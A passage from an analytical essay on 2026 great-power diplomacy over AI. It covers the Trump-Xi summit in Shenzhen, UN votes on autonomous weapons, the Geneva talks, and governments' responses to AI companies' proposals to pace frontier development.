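Trump was unenthusiastic about going further. Before the summit, he wrote on social media that super intelligence would come up but that he would like to "leave it exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he said at the summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi stressed human control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

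### Shenzhen

Bessent described the American aims for the dialogue in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before their release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Pre-release testing could become a capability limit if governments agreed to stop any model that failed, but Bessent proposed only to exchange methods. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

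Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for super intelligence, but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Undefined guardrails could mean anything from a hotline to a cap on computing power, so the two leaders agreed only that some agreement would be desirable. On the same day, Trump said that he opposed strong regulation of super intelligence and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for AI to remain under human control.

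Bessent gave a more specific account on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the commitment from a single interview:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

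A rule requiring human involvement in "any" military decision would cover a drone that picks its own target after losing its radio link and automatic guns that defend a ship against missiles, so both countries would have to change weapons they already have or want. If the rule covers only "major" operations, it might forbid little beyond letting software start a war. "Involved" is a weaker word than "control", because an officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute is involved but has little control over the decision.

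Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, mentions neither guardrails nor an agreement on military decisions. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The two accounts don't contradict each other, since Xi may have agreed to something that Beijing chose not to publish. But it is hard to hold a government to a commitment that only the other side has described. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the commitment would work.

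In the same interview, Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories must keep their lead. He called this lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that cyberattackers were using. Such a lead is clearly valuable, because the side with the better model finds the flaws in its own software first, but it falls far short of the ability to dominate another nuclear power.

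The September talks were in effect the dialogue's first round, so both governments then announced a "next" exchange. It is unclear whether that exchange took place. On 17 November it was still due, and the two governments had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Xinhua's account of Shenzhen does not mention any session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

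Vladimir Putin joined them in Shenzhen for a separate meeting. The three presidents reaffirmed in a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks. Taken literally, the sentence rules out a decisive strategic advantage, since a state that had one could win a nuclear war. But leaders have repeated the sentence since Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on it in 1985, so it's unlikely that anyone in Shenzhen was considering whether superintelligence would make it false.

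### The votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly can't bind its members, so a government gives up little by voting for a resolution. Votes against are therefore more informative than votes in favour.

The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. The resolution stressed the urgent need to address the problems such weapons raise and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. Russia and India still voted against it. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a further resolution by 156 votes to 5. The United States, which had supported the first one, joined Russia in opposing it.

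Diplomats have also dealt with military AI outside the UN. In 2023 the Biden administration wrote a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than fifty countries endorsed. That year the Netherlands also started a series of summits on the subject. At the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a non-binding text. It affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing.

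| State | First UN resolution on autonomous weapons (2023) | US-led declaration (2023) | A Coruña text (2026) | Stated position on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | Author | Did not sign | Prefers voluntary principles to a treaty; since 2025 has rejected international control of AI |
| China | Abstained | Did not endorse | Did not sign | Would ban only a narrow class of fully autonomous weapons |
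| Russia | Against | Did not endorse | Did not sign | Existing law is sufficient, and talks belong in Geneva |
| Britain | For | Endorsed | Signed | Existing law applies, with more guidance on human control |
| France | For | Endorsed | Signed | Ban weapons outside human control and regulate the rest |
| India | Against | Did not endorse | Did not sign | A treaty would be premature, and talks belong in Geneva |

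These positions mostly concern freedom to use ordinary weapons. Russia was fighting a war with drones when it voted. India worried that new rules would widen the technological gap between it and richer countries. China's proposed ban covers only weapons that meet several conditions, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they learn on their own in ways people don't expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, and the ban would leave China free to develop the swarms its officers write about.

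The American position changed with the president. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He objected to who would make the rules, which would apply to rules about chatbots as much as to rules about superintelligence. This objection also explains why Trump could refuse a mild text in A Coruña in February and discuss much the same principle with Xi in November. Trump seems readier to make such commitments to another great power than to a conference of 85 countries.

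The most puzzling case is a resolution on nuclear command. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to ask nuclear-armed states to keep human control over their command systems when they add AI. The United States, Britain and France had promised in a joint paper in 2022 to maintain human control over all actions critical to nuclear decisions, yet they voted against the resolution, as did Russia.

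The vote shows that states can reject a limit whose content they accept, since their votes against this one can't mean that they want AI to launch missiles. Nuclear-armed states generally resist other countries' attempts to set rules for their arsenals, and command systems are among their best-kept secrets. A government might also worry that countries asking for a policy now would later ask for proof. A refusal in another forum may likewise have little to do with the limit itself.

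### Geneva and A Coruña

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva, under a 1980 treaty on inhumane conventional weapons. A group of governmental experts there decides by consensus, so any member can block a result. Russia and India prefer this forum to the General Assembly, where they can lose a vote.

In 2023 the treaty's members told the group to draft "elements of an instrument" in time for their review conference in November 2026. They left open whether the instrument would be a binding treaty, a declaration or something weaker. The group could only recommend a text, which governments would still have to negotiate and adopt. By September 2025, 42 countries considered the draft good enough to start negotiations, but the United States and Russia did not join them.

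The draft would prohibit weapons that nobody could use without breaking the laws of war. It would require human judgement and control over the others, for instance by limiting the targets a weapon may attack, the area it covers and how long it operates. A drone might comply if it hunted tanks in a marked area for an hour, but it would not if it hunted anything that moved for a week. These rules all limit use, so they would not restrict the training of frontier models even if every government accepted the whole draft.

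In A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a kind of prisoner's dilemma. They wanted responsible limits but did not want to hold themselves back while Russia and China moved very fast. His reasoning suggests he thinks AI matters on the battlefield and that a slower army would be at a disadvantage. Some delegates instead attributed the small number of signatures to quarrels between the United States and its European allies, which they said had made governments wary of signing anything together.

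Sorting the commitments by what they would restrict gives a very uneven result.

| Commitment or proposal | Who has accepted it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (2024) | United States and China | Use |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (2026) | United States and China | Nothing |
| "Minimum guardrails" (2026) | Trump and Xi, according to Trump | Undefined |
| Humans involved in major military actions (2026) | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Use |
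| UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and nuclear command | Large majorities, without binding force | Use |
| US-led declaration and A Coruña text | Britain and France; the United States only the first | Use |
| Pacing proposals by AI company heads (2026) | None of the six governments | Capability, or how fast it grows |

### How governments answered the pacing proposals

The demand for capability limits in 2026 came from companies. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in frontier development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law that would let the US government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman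 of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with the limits changing over time.

Amodei's waiting period targets the rapid self-improvement on which the dominance doctrine depends. Someone who held that doctrine and trusted the American lead would see the delay as a grave danger. It would last two or three months, and Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks "mere months" could be decisive.

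Trump's administration mostly objected on other grounds. Trump's refusal in Shenzhen to allow strong regulation was general, and he had told Xi's delegation much the same in September. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg*, his technology adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves, usually by hampering smaller competitors. Sacks was accusing Anthropic of seeking a commercial advantage. His objection would have been stronger evidence of belief in a decisive lead if he had said that the plan would hand the world to China, as JD Vance suggested about a pause in 2025.

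Britain has come closest to sharing the companies' concerns. Andy Burnham also worries about self-improving AI, but his Manchester Compact would not limit capability. China has not taken up the companies' idea, and in July an article on *Qiushi*'s website had already rejected any halt to development. Chinese officials may also distrust a proposal from American companies that would fix the pace of development while those companies are ahead. France, Russia and India have not proposed capability limits.

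Governments have had little time to consider some of these ideas, since OpenAI's proposal was only days old at the start of December. Most of the ideas were also addressed to companies or Congress. No president or prime minister has yet had to accept or refuse a draft treaty that limits capability, so leaders have rejected only a general idea.

### What the refusals suggest about belief

A government that expected to win a decisive lead would refuse capability limits, but so would one that distrusted verification, wanted to protect its companies or hadn't thought much about the matter. Each of these reasons should also affect the government's other actions, so those actions can help to tell the reasons apart.

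When negotiators doubt that a limit can be verified, they argue about verification. In 1963 American and Soviet officials wanted to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections of suspicious underground tremors. The Americans asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. They settled for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from a distance. There has been no comparable public argument about AI. Trump has not said that he would accept a limit if inspectors could check it, and Xi has not offered to open a Chinese data centre in return for access to an American one. Distrust would probably become the main obstacle if serious talks began, as in the illustration with invented numbers, but it does not explain why they haven't begun.

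Commercial interest explains more of the American record. Trump resists rules on AI from California, the United Nations and the companies' own chief executives, and only the chief executives' proposals would directly slow frontier AI development. He has also let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a duty. Both decisions fit a wish to protect American companies, but a president who refused limits because he expected a decisive lead would want to keep the chips from China. The chip sales are therefore the clearest evidence that separates the two motives. The tighter rules on rented computing power in November suggest the strategic motive instead, since they cost American companies business. So does Trump's explanation in September, when he spoke of preserving leadership, although a president can also want leadership in an industry for the jobs and influence it brings.

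AI came up at all three summits, so Washington and Beijing both care about it, but they may still be indifferent to capability limits. If the two leaders had thought that the next few models would decide which of them dominated the other, they would probably have discussed what "minimum guardrails" meant before agreeing on them. Perhaps they did, and Trump preferred not to tell a television interviewer, but the Chinese account contains no mention of the agreement.

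Whether states that are behind seek limits is another test of whether they see AI as decisive, since a country that expects to lose a decisive race should want limits. China could have asked for them at three summits in 2026, but its published accounts record no such request.

States that lag behind in a weapon have refused limits on it before, even when they took the weapon very seriously. China and France both rejected the 1963 test ban, which they thought would preserve the superpowers' advantage while China and France were still building their own arsenals. China exploded its first nuclear bomb the following year. Beijing may see limits on AI capabilities the same way today, because Chinese companies are close enough to the frontier to hope to catch up, and a cap on computing power might take effect just as Huawei's chips improved. China's silence is therefore compatible both with a belief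 that AI confers a decisive lead and with the view that AI is mainly a source of economic growth.

This explanation works less well for Russia and India. Neither has a frontier project that a limit would interrupt, and neither could expect to win the race. A limit on American and Chinese models would do them little harm and, if a lead is decisive, might save their independence. Both governments have instead focused their diplomacy on keeping their freedom to build autonomous weapons, which would be of very little use against a state with a decisive strategic advantage.
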